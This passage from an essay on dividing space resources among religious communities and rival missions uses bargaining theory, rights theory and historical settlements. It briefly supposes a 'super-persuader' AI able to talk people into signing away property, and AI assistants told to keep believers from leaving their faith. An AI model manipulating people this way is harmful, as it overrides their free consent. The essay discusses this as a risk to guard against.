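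It could be hard to ensure that people decide freely about such gifts. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that can talk almost any unaided person into almost any deal, and suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. *On Owning Galaxies* argues more specifically that an advanced AI could get people to sign away all their property in a legally binding way. Communities that avoid modern technology would be the most exposed, because they might refuse to consult an AI adviser.

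### The case for satisfying cheap values first

Dividing resources equally would protect small communities, but nobody has promised to do so. If a few people or governments end up controlling the stars, a community's future depends on whether they set anything aside for it.

The very rich state that needed only to give something is an example of what Bostrom and colleagues call "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. On this view, avoiding 0% matters most, which changes how risky plans compare. Suppose one plan gives a community a 90% chance of receiving 10% of everything and otherwise nothing, while another gives it 0.1% for certain. If the community's ideal saturates below 0.1%, the second plan is better because it is certain to realise the ideal. For a linear ideal, the first plan is 90 times as good in expectation.

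They give several reasons for such generosity. Many people alive today would prefer a future that had it. Anyone unsure which values are right could honour a great many of them while giving up very little, and people who feel some duty to be charitable could fulfil it with similarly little sacrifice.

Uncertainty about who will hold power is a further reason to agree in advance to divide resources. Bostrom and colleagues observe that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives. A community would therefore gladly accept a guaranteed share instead of a chance at everything. A mission with a linear ideal lacks this motive because it values a 10% chance of everything as much as a certain tenth, but it would lose so little by agreeing that it has hardly any reason to object.

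In Forethought's example of such a settlement, people with ordinary moral views would turn the Milky Way into the kind of utopia they want, and total utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible, would take every other galaxy within reach. Each side would get nearly everything it hoped for. If a communal coalition and an expanding mission divided space in the same way, the mission would give up at most one star in five million.

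Bostrom and colleagues limit the argument to values that have a little support, face no direct opposition and compete with other values only for resources. Religious cases often don't meet these conditions. A mission that regards a community's worship as idolatry opposes the community directly, and so does a government that thinks the community mistreats its children. Abundant resources would not stop a majority from banning things it doesn't value but a minority values highly, a risk Forethought warns about.

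### Growing families and exaggerated needs

A community's needs are easy to meet only while it stays small, and some communities now double about every 20 years. Bostrom and colleagues, writing about digital minds, suggest that anyone who creates a new being should first set aside enough for it to live well. The equivalent for a religious community would be a fixed endowment that founders share with all their descendants. If each founder started with 10⁸ stars and the community doubled every 20 years, members would still have one star each after about 530 years.

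A fixed endowment limits a community's claim on others without limiting births. It is fair to outsiders but less fair to the last generation, who would be poor because of their ancestors' religious choices. If everyone expected outsiders to help, the endowment would no longer be a limit, but if outsiders refused, children would suffer for decisions they did not make. A cap on births would avoid that dilemma, but a community that considers large families a religious duty would see the cap as a ban on its faith.

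Dividing the stars in several rounds rewards growth even more. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* proposes allocating everything within 1,000 light years now and leaving each further 1,000-light-year shell to a future contest or civic process. A commenter replied that people could win later rounds by cloning themselves, or by having many descendants and aligning them to their own values. The post's author would count clones as one person and treat forced alignment as a violation of rights. But strictly religious parents have long raised many children in their own values, and it would be hard to write a rule that banned forced alignment but still allowed a strict religious upbringing. If later rounds went by headcount, a community that doubled every 20 years would have 32 times as many claimants after a century.

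Communities may also exaggerate their needs. Under Nash's rule, a community gets what it says it needs, up to half of everything. It has no reason to exaggerate if extra stars are worthless to it, but it does if it expects to grow or can trade the surplus for something else. Allowing such trade keeps surplus stars from going unused, but it also makes honest statements of need less likely.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives even a community with no wishes beyond its needs a reason to exaggerate them, because it always gives the community less than s, the share it needs. To get what it needs, a community that needs 1% should claim 1.01%, and one that needs 30% should claim about 43%. A community that needs half or more should claim to need everything. If the mission believes these claims, the community gets min(s, 1/2), the same share Nash's rule would give it for telling the truth.

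The mission could partly check such claims against what communities use today, since present consumption and a family's farmland are easy to measure. But nobody can measure how long a community means to last, and a sincere wish to store fuel for the far future could justify a claim of almost any size.

### The same bargain, early and late

Forethought notes that Nash bargaining can give very different results depending on when it happens. People who are still poor may be content once they have the goods that satiate quickly. Once they are rich, their remaining wishes satiate slowly and take far more to satisfy.

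The effect can be large for a believer with mixed ideals. Suppose a community puts a weight of 0.99 on its own practice, which saturates at 1% of all resources, and a weight of 0.01 on a linear universal ideal. If it bargains with a rival mission before either holds any resources, Nash's rule gives the community 1%, because a larger share would add almost nothing to its total value and would considerably reduce the mission's.

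Now suppose the world guarantees the community that 1% in advance, and the two then bargain over the rest, which neither gets if talks fail. The community's practice is safe either way, so it no longer affects the calculation. The gains are 0.01(x − s) for the community and 1 − x for the mission, and their product is largest at x = (1 + s)/2, or 50.5%. With the same values, the community gets just over half of everything in this later bargain, compared with 1% in a single early one.

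This complicates the case for first satisfying the values that need few resources. Giving them priority within a single settlement takes almost nothing from the mission, but guaranteeing them earlier in time strengthens the bargaining position of every community that has even a faint universal wish. With good advice, a community would try to secure its valley before it discussed the galaxies, and the mission would insist on one comprehensive treaty.

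### Children who want to leave

A guarantee to a community is also a guarantee to the adults who run it. The best-known legal test of their authority over children is *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, which the United States Supreme Court decided in 1972. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Three fathers from Amish communities kept their children, aged 14 and 15, at home after the eighth grade, and a court fined them $5 each.

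The Court sided with the fathers. Chief Justice Burger relied on the Amish's three centuries of self-sufficiency and reasoned that one or two more years of school would do little for children whom the community was already training for farm and household work. The ruling settled the dispute between the parents and the state but left open what should happen if a child wanted to go to high school and the parents refused, because nobody had shown that any of these children wanted to go. Justice Douglas, dissenting in part, thought the Court should have asked the children. Only one, Frieda Yoder, had testified about her own views, and she agreed with her father.

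About 15% of Amish children don't join the church as adults, so people with eight grades of schooling can leave. They enter a country with jobs, roads and often relatives who left earlier. A teenager in a lone district around another star would need a ship, somewhere to go and enough education to live there, and the trip would take years at best.

In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), members expelled from a Hutterite colony in Manitoba for joining the Radio Church of God sought a share of the colony's assets. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled that they had no share because they had agreed to hold everything in common. If a community pooled billions of stars on the same terms, a member who left would have no claim to any of them.

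A division could avoid this by giving each child a personal share at adulthood that neither parents nor elders could claim. The share need not be large, since a millionth of one person's 10⁸ stars would still be 100 stars. Communities that practise common ownership would object that this rule destroys what they are trying to preserve. A narrower rule might leave their property alone and have outsiders pay for passage and a new start for those who leave. That would take very little from anyone, but somebody would still have to tell the children about the offer.

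### When the mission wants the members too

So far, this section has considered a mission that claims only stars. Many missions also claim people, and how hard they are to live beside depends on which of the four forms of universal claim they make.

A mission that wants as many worshippers as possible is the easiest kind for a community to live alongside. An average star could supply about 4 × 10²¹ people with 10 kilowatts each, whereas converting every Amish person alive would add only 421,200 worshippers. The mission should therefore gladly promise to leave the Amish alone in exchange for one more star.

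A mission that measures success by the share of existing people it converts has less reason to acquire stars and more reason to seek converts among the Amish. If all the Amish refused but everyone else in a population of ten billion joined, the mission would still reach 99.996% of its ideal, so it could accept failing to convert them.

If only complete conversion counts, one refusal is enough to defeat the mission. The community loses everything if it converts, the mission loses everything if it doesn't, and no transfer of stars changes either result. The only compromise under both bargaining rules is a coin toss between the two outcomes, which neither side is likely to accept. The Amish would not be the last obstacle, either. If each of ten billion people had a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, we would expect about 10,000 refusals. Anyone could also pretend to refuse in order to get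 paid, and a convert who joined for money might not count. The ideal would be equally fulfilled if the last unbelievers died without children, so this mission has a motive to oppose any promise that the community will be permanent.

The Ottoman Empire shows how communities can live for centuries under rulers who hold a universal faith. Its Greek Orthodox, Armenian and Jewish subjects ran their own schools and courts and followed their own family law, under religious leaders the sultan recognised. Historians call these communities millets, though the system became uniform only in the nineteenth century. The arrangement was unequal, and non-Muslims long paid a special tax. They could convert to Islam, but a Muslim who converted to another faith risked execution until the sultan promised in 1844 to end the practice.

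The millets let a community keep its own law without its own territory, but they left the individual dependent on the community's leaders. In 1846 the Armenian patriarch in Constantinople excommunicated Armenians who accepted the teaching of American Protestant missionaries. Marriage, burial and much ordinary business went through the patriarchate, so they lost their legal standing along with their church. Converts had been free to change their beliefs, but they had no secure community to join until the government recognised a separate Protestant community in 1847 and gave it a charter in 1850.

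The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, are the extreme case of a closed community. They may number from a few dozen to a few hundred, and they drive off strangers with arrows. India forbids anyone to approach, partly because ordinary diseases could kill people who have never been exposed to them. In November 2018 John Allen Chau, a young American missionary, paid fishermen to take him there, and the islanders killed him. The police arrested people who had helped him. The authorities left his body on the island and did not prosecute the islanders.

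India's policy requires outsiders to stay away, whatever they want to bring. No outsider speaks the islanders' language well enough to ask whether they all agree, and a curious islander has no way to hear the gospel or see a school. Missing a hundred people like this leaves out only about one hundred-millionth of the work of a mission that aims to offer these things, but it means that a mission that must be complete to succeed has achieved nothing.

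A mission that seeks only to offer its message leaves the most room for a settlement, because each person needs to hear it properly only once. The Amish already ask young adults to choose whether to be baptized. A district could let missionaries speak to each of them once before that choice, perhaps in exchange for a guarantee that the district could remain permanently. If the visits persuaded a further 5% of each generation to leave, retention would fall from 85% to 80%, and with five children per family the district would still double every generation.

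Better technology could let either side upset this bargain. If a missionary used a super-persuader, a single hearing would be close to compulsion. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* expects believers to tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and expects others to copy them. An adult might be entitled to give that instruction. But if parents gave it for a six-year-old, the young woman who met the missionary twelve years later would be legally free to leave but might no longer be able to want to.

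## Dividing resources between rival missions

A mission that bargains with an Amish district can leave it a few stars and lose almost nothing. Two missions that each want to fill every world with their own worshippers have a harder problem, because each wants every star the other uses. They may still be able to trade, but their gains depend on what else they value and how much each minds the other's success.

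### Same devotion, different gods

Forethought imagines three people. Annie and Bob both care about spiritual worship but disagree over which deity to worship, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with Bob, even though she seems to have more in common with Bob.

Suppose Annie, Bob and Claudia each own one galaxy. Annie and Claudia might agree to fill both of theirs with planets where people worship Annie's god among protected forests. If each galaxy then gives each woman 90% of the value she could have got from it, each ends up with 1.8 galaxies' worth of value instead of 1. Annie and Bob can't gain this way. If half the people in their two galaxies worship her god and half worship his, each gets half the value of two galaxies, the same as without a deal.

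The example assumes that nobody can worship both gods at once. That is true of most Christians and Muslims, but many Chinese temples house the Buddha, Laozi and Confucius together, and a visitor can burn incense to all three. Two missions whose religions allow the worship of other gods could share a galaxy much as Annie and Claudia do.

Even a perfect combination would only double what each of two equal parties gets, since the best outcome for either is to have both galaxies used exactly as it wishes. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that a hundredfold gain from combining would require something nearly ideal for 100 different value systems, which probably doesn't exist in most cases.

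### When each dislikes the other's worship

So far Annie has been indifferent to Bob's worship. But many missionaries think that worshipping the wrong god does harm. Let a be the share of all resources that mission A fills with its own worship and b the share that mission B fills with its own. Let k be the harm each sees in a unit of the other's worship, compared with the good of a unit of its own. Then

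u_A = a − k · b

u_B = b − k · a

If they split everything equally, each gets (1 − k)/2.

| k | Equal shares (A and B each) | A takes everything (A, B) | Nobody settles anything (A and B each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1, −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1, −2 | 0 |

When k is 0.5, both missions still prefer an equal split to an empty cosmos, but a mission with less than a third of the stars prefers an empty cosmos. When k is 1, each cares only about its lead over the other, so whatever one gains the other loses. When k is above 1, both prefer an empty cosmos to an equal split. When k is 2, for example, a mission needs more than two-thirds of the stars to be better off than in an empty cosmos, so at most one of them can be.

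An agreement to leave the stars alone would be hard to keep. Suppose k is 2, and each mission controls half the stars and promises to leave them empty. Whatever B does, A gains 0.5 by breaking its promise and filling its own half. The same is true for B, but if both cheat, each ends up at −0.5, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both do worse than if they had kept their promises.

A high k also removes one of the usual reasons to avoid war, which is that war destroys resources. If the missions fought for everything with even odds and no damage, each would expect (1 − k)/2, the same as from an equal split. If the war destroyed a share d of the resources, each would expect (1 − d)(1 − k)/2. This is worse than a split when k is below 1 but better when k is above 1, because the destruction leaves less room for the other side's worship. The formula leaves out the deaths and suffering of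 war, which most believers would consider reason enough not to fight.

Nobody has measured k, and it could be negative. A Baptist who regrets that a village became Methodist may still much prefer that to the village staying pagan. With k at −0.8, an equal split gives each mission 0.9, almost as much as it would get from having all the resources.

### Should other people's worship count?

Dividing an empty cosmos is an example of a problem in the theory of rights. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen showed that respecting individual liberty can lead to a result that everyone would prefer to avoid. His example has two characters, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

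Prude would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would happily read it, but as Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains, he would like even more to see Prude read it, because his wish to corrupt exceeds his wish to be corrupted. There are three possible outcomes, and three judgements about them:

- Nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it, because Prude may decide what he reads himself.
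- Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it, because Lewd may decide too.
- Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it, because both men prefer that.

These judgements form a cycle, as Econlib explains, so no outcome is best. The last judgement relies on the Pareto principle, which holds that one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it. Sen gave up the principle as a universal rule. Two missions with k = 2 face a similar conflict. If each has a right to fill its own half of the stars, both will do so, and both will like the result less than an empty cosmos.

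*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) keeps both rights and the Pareto principle by letting people give up their rights. Prude and Lewd could sign a contract, and so could the missions. This is a good answer if somebody can enforce the contract, but otherwise the prisoner's dilemma remains.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that a society that treats people as equals should give weight to their personal preferences, about what they themselves do or get, and not to their external preferences, about what others do or get. BLTC Research's *Preference* explains that he excluded external preferences because they lead to double counting. If A's members want a planet for themselves and also want B's members not to have one, adding up everyone's preferences counts A's side twice.

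Large majorities make this more serious. Chang discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority dislikes even knowing that a minority lives among it. The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that no real majority would feel strongly enough to outweigh the minority's suffering. Chang answers that the feeling need not be strong if the majority is large enough. In the notation above, if A has 99 members for every member of B, B's worship lowers the sum of everyone's satisfaction whenever k exceeds 1/99. Leaving a planet empty would then be better than letting B use it, even if A could not use it.

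If we ignore external preferences when dividing the stars, we treat k as 0 and each mission gets half. Each mission's followers may still rate this outcome at −0.5 by their own standards, but they can't claim a larger share because they dislike the other mission.

Many believers would object that this treats love as meddling. If A's members believe that B's worshippers will suffer forever, wanting to stop that worship is no more meddlesome than wanting to rescue someone else's child from a burning house. Anyone who adopts a rule that excludes this wish seems to reject their theology without argument.

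Part of the answer is that B's members may feel the same concern for A's. As John Locke wrote in his *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), "every church is orthodox to itself". If concern for souls entitled A to some of B's stars, it would also entitle B to some of A's. But this symmetry persuades only people willing to judge the dispute from outside, and a believer certain of being right may not be willing.

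The believer's reason for objecting to B also matters. Someone concerned for B's souls would stop worrying if they learned that God saves sincere outsiders, and k would fall to about 0. This believer mainly needs a chance to persuade B's members, which takes few resources and which Dworkin's rule doesn't forbid. Someone who thinks idolatry insults God would object as much as before, and only this second believer needs B's worlds to stand empty.

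### Living apart

The simplest settlement gives each mission its own territory. In the formula above, this achieves nothing because A objects equally to each unit of rival worship, wherever it happens. For example, a believer who thinks God hates idolatry has no reason to object less to idolatry ten million light years away.

But much religious hostility is about neighbours. People mind a rival's temple in their street, rival preachers at their children's school, or a rival majority that could outvote them. Suppose k is 2 for a rival's worship in the same galaxy and 0.1 for a rival's worship in any other. If the two missions share every galaxy equally, each gets −0.5, but if each takes half the galaxies, each gets 0.45.

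Separate territories suit missions that only want more worshippers. Missions that want to convert existing people would need access to the other side's worlds, so they might accept a treaty that divides the empty galaxies but lets both sides preach on inhabited worlds.

### Goods that rival faiths share

The missions could also spend their resources on something they both value. Suppose there are n equally large missions, and let w be the value of a shared good compared with each mission's own worship. If every mission spends its share on its own worship, each gets (1 − k(n − 1))/n. If they all spend everything on the shared good, each gets w. Sharing is therefore better for all of them when

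w > (1 − k(n − 1))/n

| Number of missions | Minimum w when k = 0 | Minimum w when k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Two missions that don't mind each other's worship should put their resources into a shared good, rather than split them equally, only if each values that good at least half as much as its own worship. For ten missions that mildly dislike each other's worship, the threshold falls to about a hundredth. Dislike makes sharing more attractive because a split would give most of the cosmos to worship that each mission dislikes.

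The shared good is harder to define. In 1993, religious leaders from many traditions signed a declaration issued by the Parliament of the World's Religions, a gathering in Chicago, that committed them to non-violence, a just economic order, truthfulness, and equal rights for men and women. Hans Küng, the Catholic theologian who drafted it, left out the name of God so that Buddhists could sign.

Most of the goods in such declarations need few resources, so the faiths could agree on them and still disagree about how to divide nearly all the stars. To settle that disagreement, they would need to share an ideal that more resources would always advance, such as more people living good lives, more knowledge or more beauty. Many believers value these things, but a missionary may think that a galaxy of happy people who have never heard of God lacks what matters most.

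Christians and Muslims might do better, because both say they worship the God of Abraham. The Second Vatican Council taught that Muslims adore the one God together with Catholics. If a Catholic mission and a Muslim mission each value the other's worship at 0.6 of their own, k is −0.6 and an equal split gives each 0.8. But Christians disagree about whether Muslims worship the same God. In 2015 Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois, suspended a professor, Larycia Hawkins, after she wrote that they do, and she left soon afterwards.

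Rivals can also share an aim that harms others. Forethought warns that people might pool their resources to punish wrongdoers excessively. In 1529, Catholic and Lutheran members of the imperial diet, the Holy Roman Empire's assembly, agreed on very little but jointly made rebaptizing adults a capital crime. Their target was the Anabaptists, from whom the Amish descend.

### Pooling resources and free riding

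Forethought gives an example of how much a large group could gain by pooling resources. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each can use it either to simulate copies of themselves, which only they value, or to create something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. Without an agreement, they all make copies, and each person gets 1 unit of value. If they all create the shared good instead, each person gets 1,000 units, because they value all million galaxies at a thousandth of a unit per galaxy.

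A second example adds basic needs. Ten billion people share $100 trillion, and each values copies of themselves five billion times as much as the shared good:

| | Basic needs | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls everything | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Equal wealth, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal wealth, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

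Everyone in this example is almost entirely selfish, but if they coordinate, nearly all the money goes to the shared good. Each person gets $10 billion of spending on it for every dollar they give up, because everyone else gives up a dollar too.

Religion fits the example imperfectly. Believers in the same faith already want the same worship, so the gain from pooling depends on the number of rival ideals, not the number of people. Forethought describes a related problem, in which a nationalist who values the good of the nation 100 times as much as the good of everyone would rather pool with a billion compatriots than with ten billion strangers. Likewise, a Christian who values Christian worship 100 times as much as a good that all humanity shares should pool with 2.3 billion other Christians and leave everyone else out.

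The gain also disappears if people always spend a fixed share of their wealth on shared goods, however cheap those goods become. Forethought thinks most people behave this way today, and Christians' nearly constant spending on foreign missions looks similar.

Shared goods also face a free-rider problem, because each person would most like to spend their own galaxy on themselves while everyone else contributes. They could sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, but a single stubborn or confused person would then block it. If only 90% of people need to sign, each person will probably conclude that the contract will succeed or fail without them, and keep their resources. With advanced technology, people might even alter their own minds so that they no longer valued the shared good, and nobody could then expect them to contribute.

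Forethought concludes that government taxation is the best method currently known. It also describes a stranger possibility, evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains enormous numbers of beings who reason as you do, your choice to fund a shared good is evidence that they will fund it too, which gives you a reason not to free-ride. This works only for people who accept that such evidence is a reason to act and that the distant beings exist.

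A few large missions could avoid much of the problem. If only two churches are bargaining, each knows that the deal fails without it, so a contract that needs both signatures is practical. Their leaders would still have to keep individual congregations from breaking away.

Taxes for religious purposes have often left some people discontented. In 1784 Virginia's legislature considered a tax to support Christian teachers that would have let each taxpayer choose which denomination received the money. James Madison wrote a petition against it, arguing among other things that a government able to take threepence for one religion could force people to conform to any other. Baptists and Presbyterians also petitioned against it, though they would have received some of the money, and the bill failed.

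### Why money can make things worse

Trades like these work only if people will give up some of what they value when they get enough in return. Some believers refuse on principle, and an offer of payment can make them angrier. Psychologists call a value sacred if people will not trade it for any material benefit.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested how people with sacred values respond to offers. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All opposed compromise on the issues, but only some considered the issues sacred. For example, 46% of the settlers said that Jews must never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit to their people.

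Each person read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. One version for settlers went as follows:

- Basic deal: Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank, takes in no refugees and lives beside a Palestinian state.
- Material offer: the same, and the United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- Symbolic concession: the same as the basic deal, and Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

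The material offer reduced opposition among people who did not consider the issue sacred, as an economist would expect, but it increased both anger and support for violence against the deal among those who did. The same pattern appeared when the offer to Palestinians was $1,000 a year for each family for ten years, and when the benefit was a life free of war rather than money.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on people with sacred values. They roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among students, and the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack among refugees. Settlers' support for violence also fell on average, but the statistical evidence for this was weaker. The concessions apparently didn't work by making the deal seem more practical. Israel would take in no refugees under the basic deal anyway, so renouncing the right of return changed nothing in practice,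 and people who read about this concession were no more confident that the deal would succeed.

According to Library of Social Science (2018), Atran and his colleagues report that material offers have also backfired in studies of Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Atran as saying that this happens with values that did not begin as religious, such as Iran's claim to nuclear technology. The same group of researchers produced these results, and no independent team seems to have repeated the original experiment directly. The deals were also hypothetical, so we know less about what people would accept than about what they say. *The price of your soul* (Berns, Bell and colleagues, 2012) notes that researchers can rarely make such choices real in a laboratory.

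A later study of the same conflict was more encouraging about bargaining. Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, asked 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis in 2022 to rank peace deals made up of eight components. From the rankings, they estimated that 55 of the 256 possible deals were better than the status quo for both peoples on average. Palestinians valued free access to holy sites, and Israelis did not mind granting it.

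The two studies are compatible. Cavatorta and colleagues assumed that people make trade-offs and estimated averages, which can hide a minority who refuse. A quarter of Israelis ranked the status quo above every deal they saw. All 55 deals also included Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, which is largely symbolic. Israelis who had been victims of the conflict or knew a victim accepted only 23 deals, compared with 99 for other Israelis. The survey took place before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza.

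This suggests that mission A should not offer its rival B a thousand galaxies to stop preaching on a world that B believes it has a sacred duty to convert. A might do better to renounce a similar claim of its own.

### Threats

Whatever makes a mission willing to trade also gives others a way to threaten it. If mission A cares intensely about something that mission B doesn't care about, B could commit to doing what A abhors unless A hands over resources. A loses the resources if it gives in, and may lose far more if it refuses and B carries out the threat. Either way, A would have been better off if B had never existed. In bargaining terms, the threat worsens A's disagreement point, which is the outcome A gets if the two reach no deal.

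Forethought argues that carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of the gains from trade, because many moral views give more weight to bad things than to good ones. Suppose a mission considers one desecrated world as bad as 1,000 believing worlds are good. If rivals carried out threats on one world in 1,000, the mission would lose roughly everything it had gained on the others. Scrupulous parties would do worst, since they would face threats without making any.

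Pooling may add to the danger, because a group that cares about the same things can be threatened all at once. A law against threats is the obvious remedy, but Forethought doubts that all parties would agree to an effective one or that it would last.

### Dividing the world between Spain and Portugal

Governments and churches have tried to divide territory between missions, with mixed success. In 1493 Pope Alexander VI granted Castile the lands beyond a line in the Atlantic and instructed it to convert their inhabitants. Portugal objected, and in the Treaty of Tordesillas of June 1494 the two crowns moved the line to 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Portugal took the lands east of the line and Castile took those to the west.

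Because both crowns were Catholic, a Spaniard could be glad when a Portuguese friar saved a soul, so k was probably negative and the two were mainly rivals for land and trade. The border still caused trouble, because nobody could measure longitude accurately at sea and the treaty did not fix a line on the far side of the globe. Both crowns claimed the Moluccas, the spice islands in what is now Indonesia, until Spain gave up its claim in 1529 for 350,000 ducats. Spain later colonised the Philippines, although they lay on Portugal's side.

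Missionaries quarrelled too. In 1585 Pope Gregory XIII reserved Japan for the Jesuits, who worked under Portuguese patronage. But Franciscans arrived from the Spanish Philippines in 1593, and the two orders blamed each other when the Japanese government turned against Christians.

The treaty formally lasted 256 years. In 1750 Spain and Portugal replaced the line in South America with a border based mostly on who had settled where, because Portuguese colonists in Brazil had long since moved far beyond the line. Nobody had consulted the people who lived on either side of it, and other powers had never accepted the division. Francis I of France is supposed to have asked to see the clause in Adam's will that left him out, and the English and Dutch had no reason to obey a pope after they became Protestant.

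### One ruler, one faith

The Peace of Augsburg is a closer parallel, because the parties considered each other heretics. In 1555 the princes of the Holy Roman Empire agreed that each could choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his territory. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave. Some cities where both Catholics and Lutherans already worshipped had to keep tolerating both.

The peace held for 63 years, with smaller conflicts along the way. One weakness was that it covered only Catholics and Lutherans. The ruler of the Palatinate, one of the most important German states, became a Calvinist in the 1560s and so had no clear protection. Another weakness was that a territory's religion depended on its ruler's conscience. A Catholic bishop who ruled a territory was supposed to give it up if he converted, but Lutherans never accepted that clause. When the archbishop of Cologne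 became a Protestant in 1582 and tried to keep his lands, he started a five-year war. By 1618, when Protestant nobles in Bohemia rebelled against their Catholic king, neither side trusted the empire's courts or its diet to settle disputes. The Thirty Years' War that followed killed several million people.

The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, repaired much of this. It gave Calvinists legal recognition, and in most territories it fixed public worship as it had been in 1624, so a ruler who converted could no longer make his subjects convert too. It also stopped the Catholic majority in the diet from outvoting Protestants on religious questions. These arrangements lasted until the Holy Roman Empire dissolved in 1806.

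A settlement of this kind, applied to space, would stop rivals from winning a whole galaxy by converting its ruler. It would also make the division of territory permanent, which a mission that expects to persuade people would consider a serious drawback.

### Protestants who shared out the mission field

In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, many Protestant missionary societies made comity agreements, under which each worked in a separate region. They had too few missionaries and too little money to duplicate one another's work, and most thought a convert to a neighbouring denomination was nearly as good as one of their own.

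One early agreement to divide territory failed within about 20 years because the converts had no part in making it. In the 1830s the Wesleyan Methodists agreed to leave Samoa to the London Missionary Society and concentrate on Tonga and Fiji. Their missionary left Samoa in 1839, but many Samoan Methodists, who had received their faith through Tongan relatives and teachers, refused to change churches. Methodists in Australia sent a new missionary to Samoa in 1857.

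Mexican Protestants had similar complaints after American mission boards met in Cincinnati in 1914 and reassigned territory in Mexico among their denominations. The "Plan de Cincinnati" transferred some congregations to another denomination, and critics renamed it the "Plan de Asesinato", or assassination plan.

The agreement in the Philippines was more successful. American Presbyterians, Methodists and United Brethren formed an Evangelical Union in 1901 and divided the islands among themselves, leaving Manila open to all. Other societies joined later. The division largely held for about 40 years, until the Second World War, though it was already weakening by then. Filipinos moved around the country and wanted to keep their own churches, local Christians were taking over from the foreign boards that had signed, and Seventh-day Adventists and other newcomers had never agreed to stay out of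 anyone's region. In 1948 several of the churches merged and no longer needed a border between them.

Charles Brent, the Episcopal bishop in Manila, kept his missionaries out of the agreement by which the other societies divided the Filipinos among themselves. Most of those Filipinos were already Catholic, and the Catholic Church was not a party to the agreement. Brent didn't want to set up an altar against the Catholic one, so he sent his missionaries mainly to people who were not Christians.
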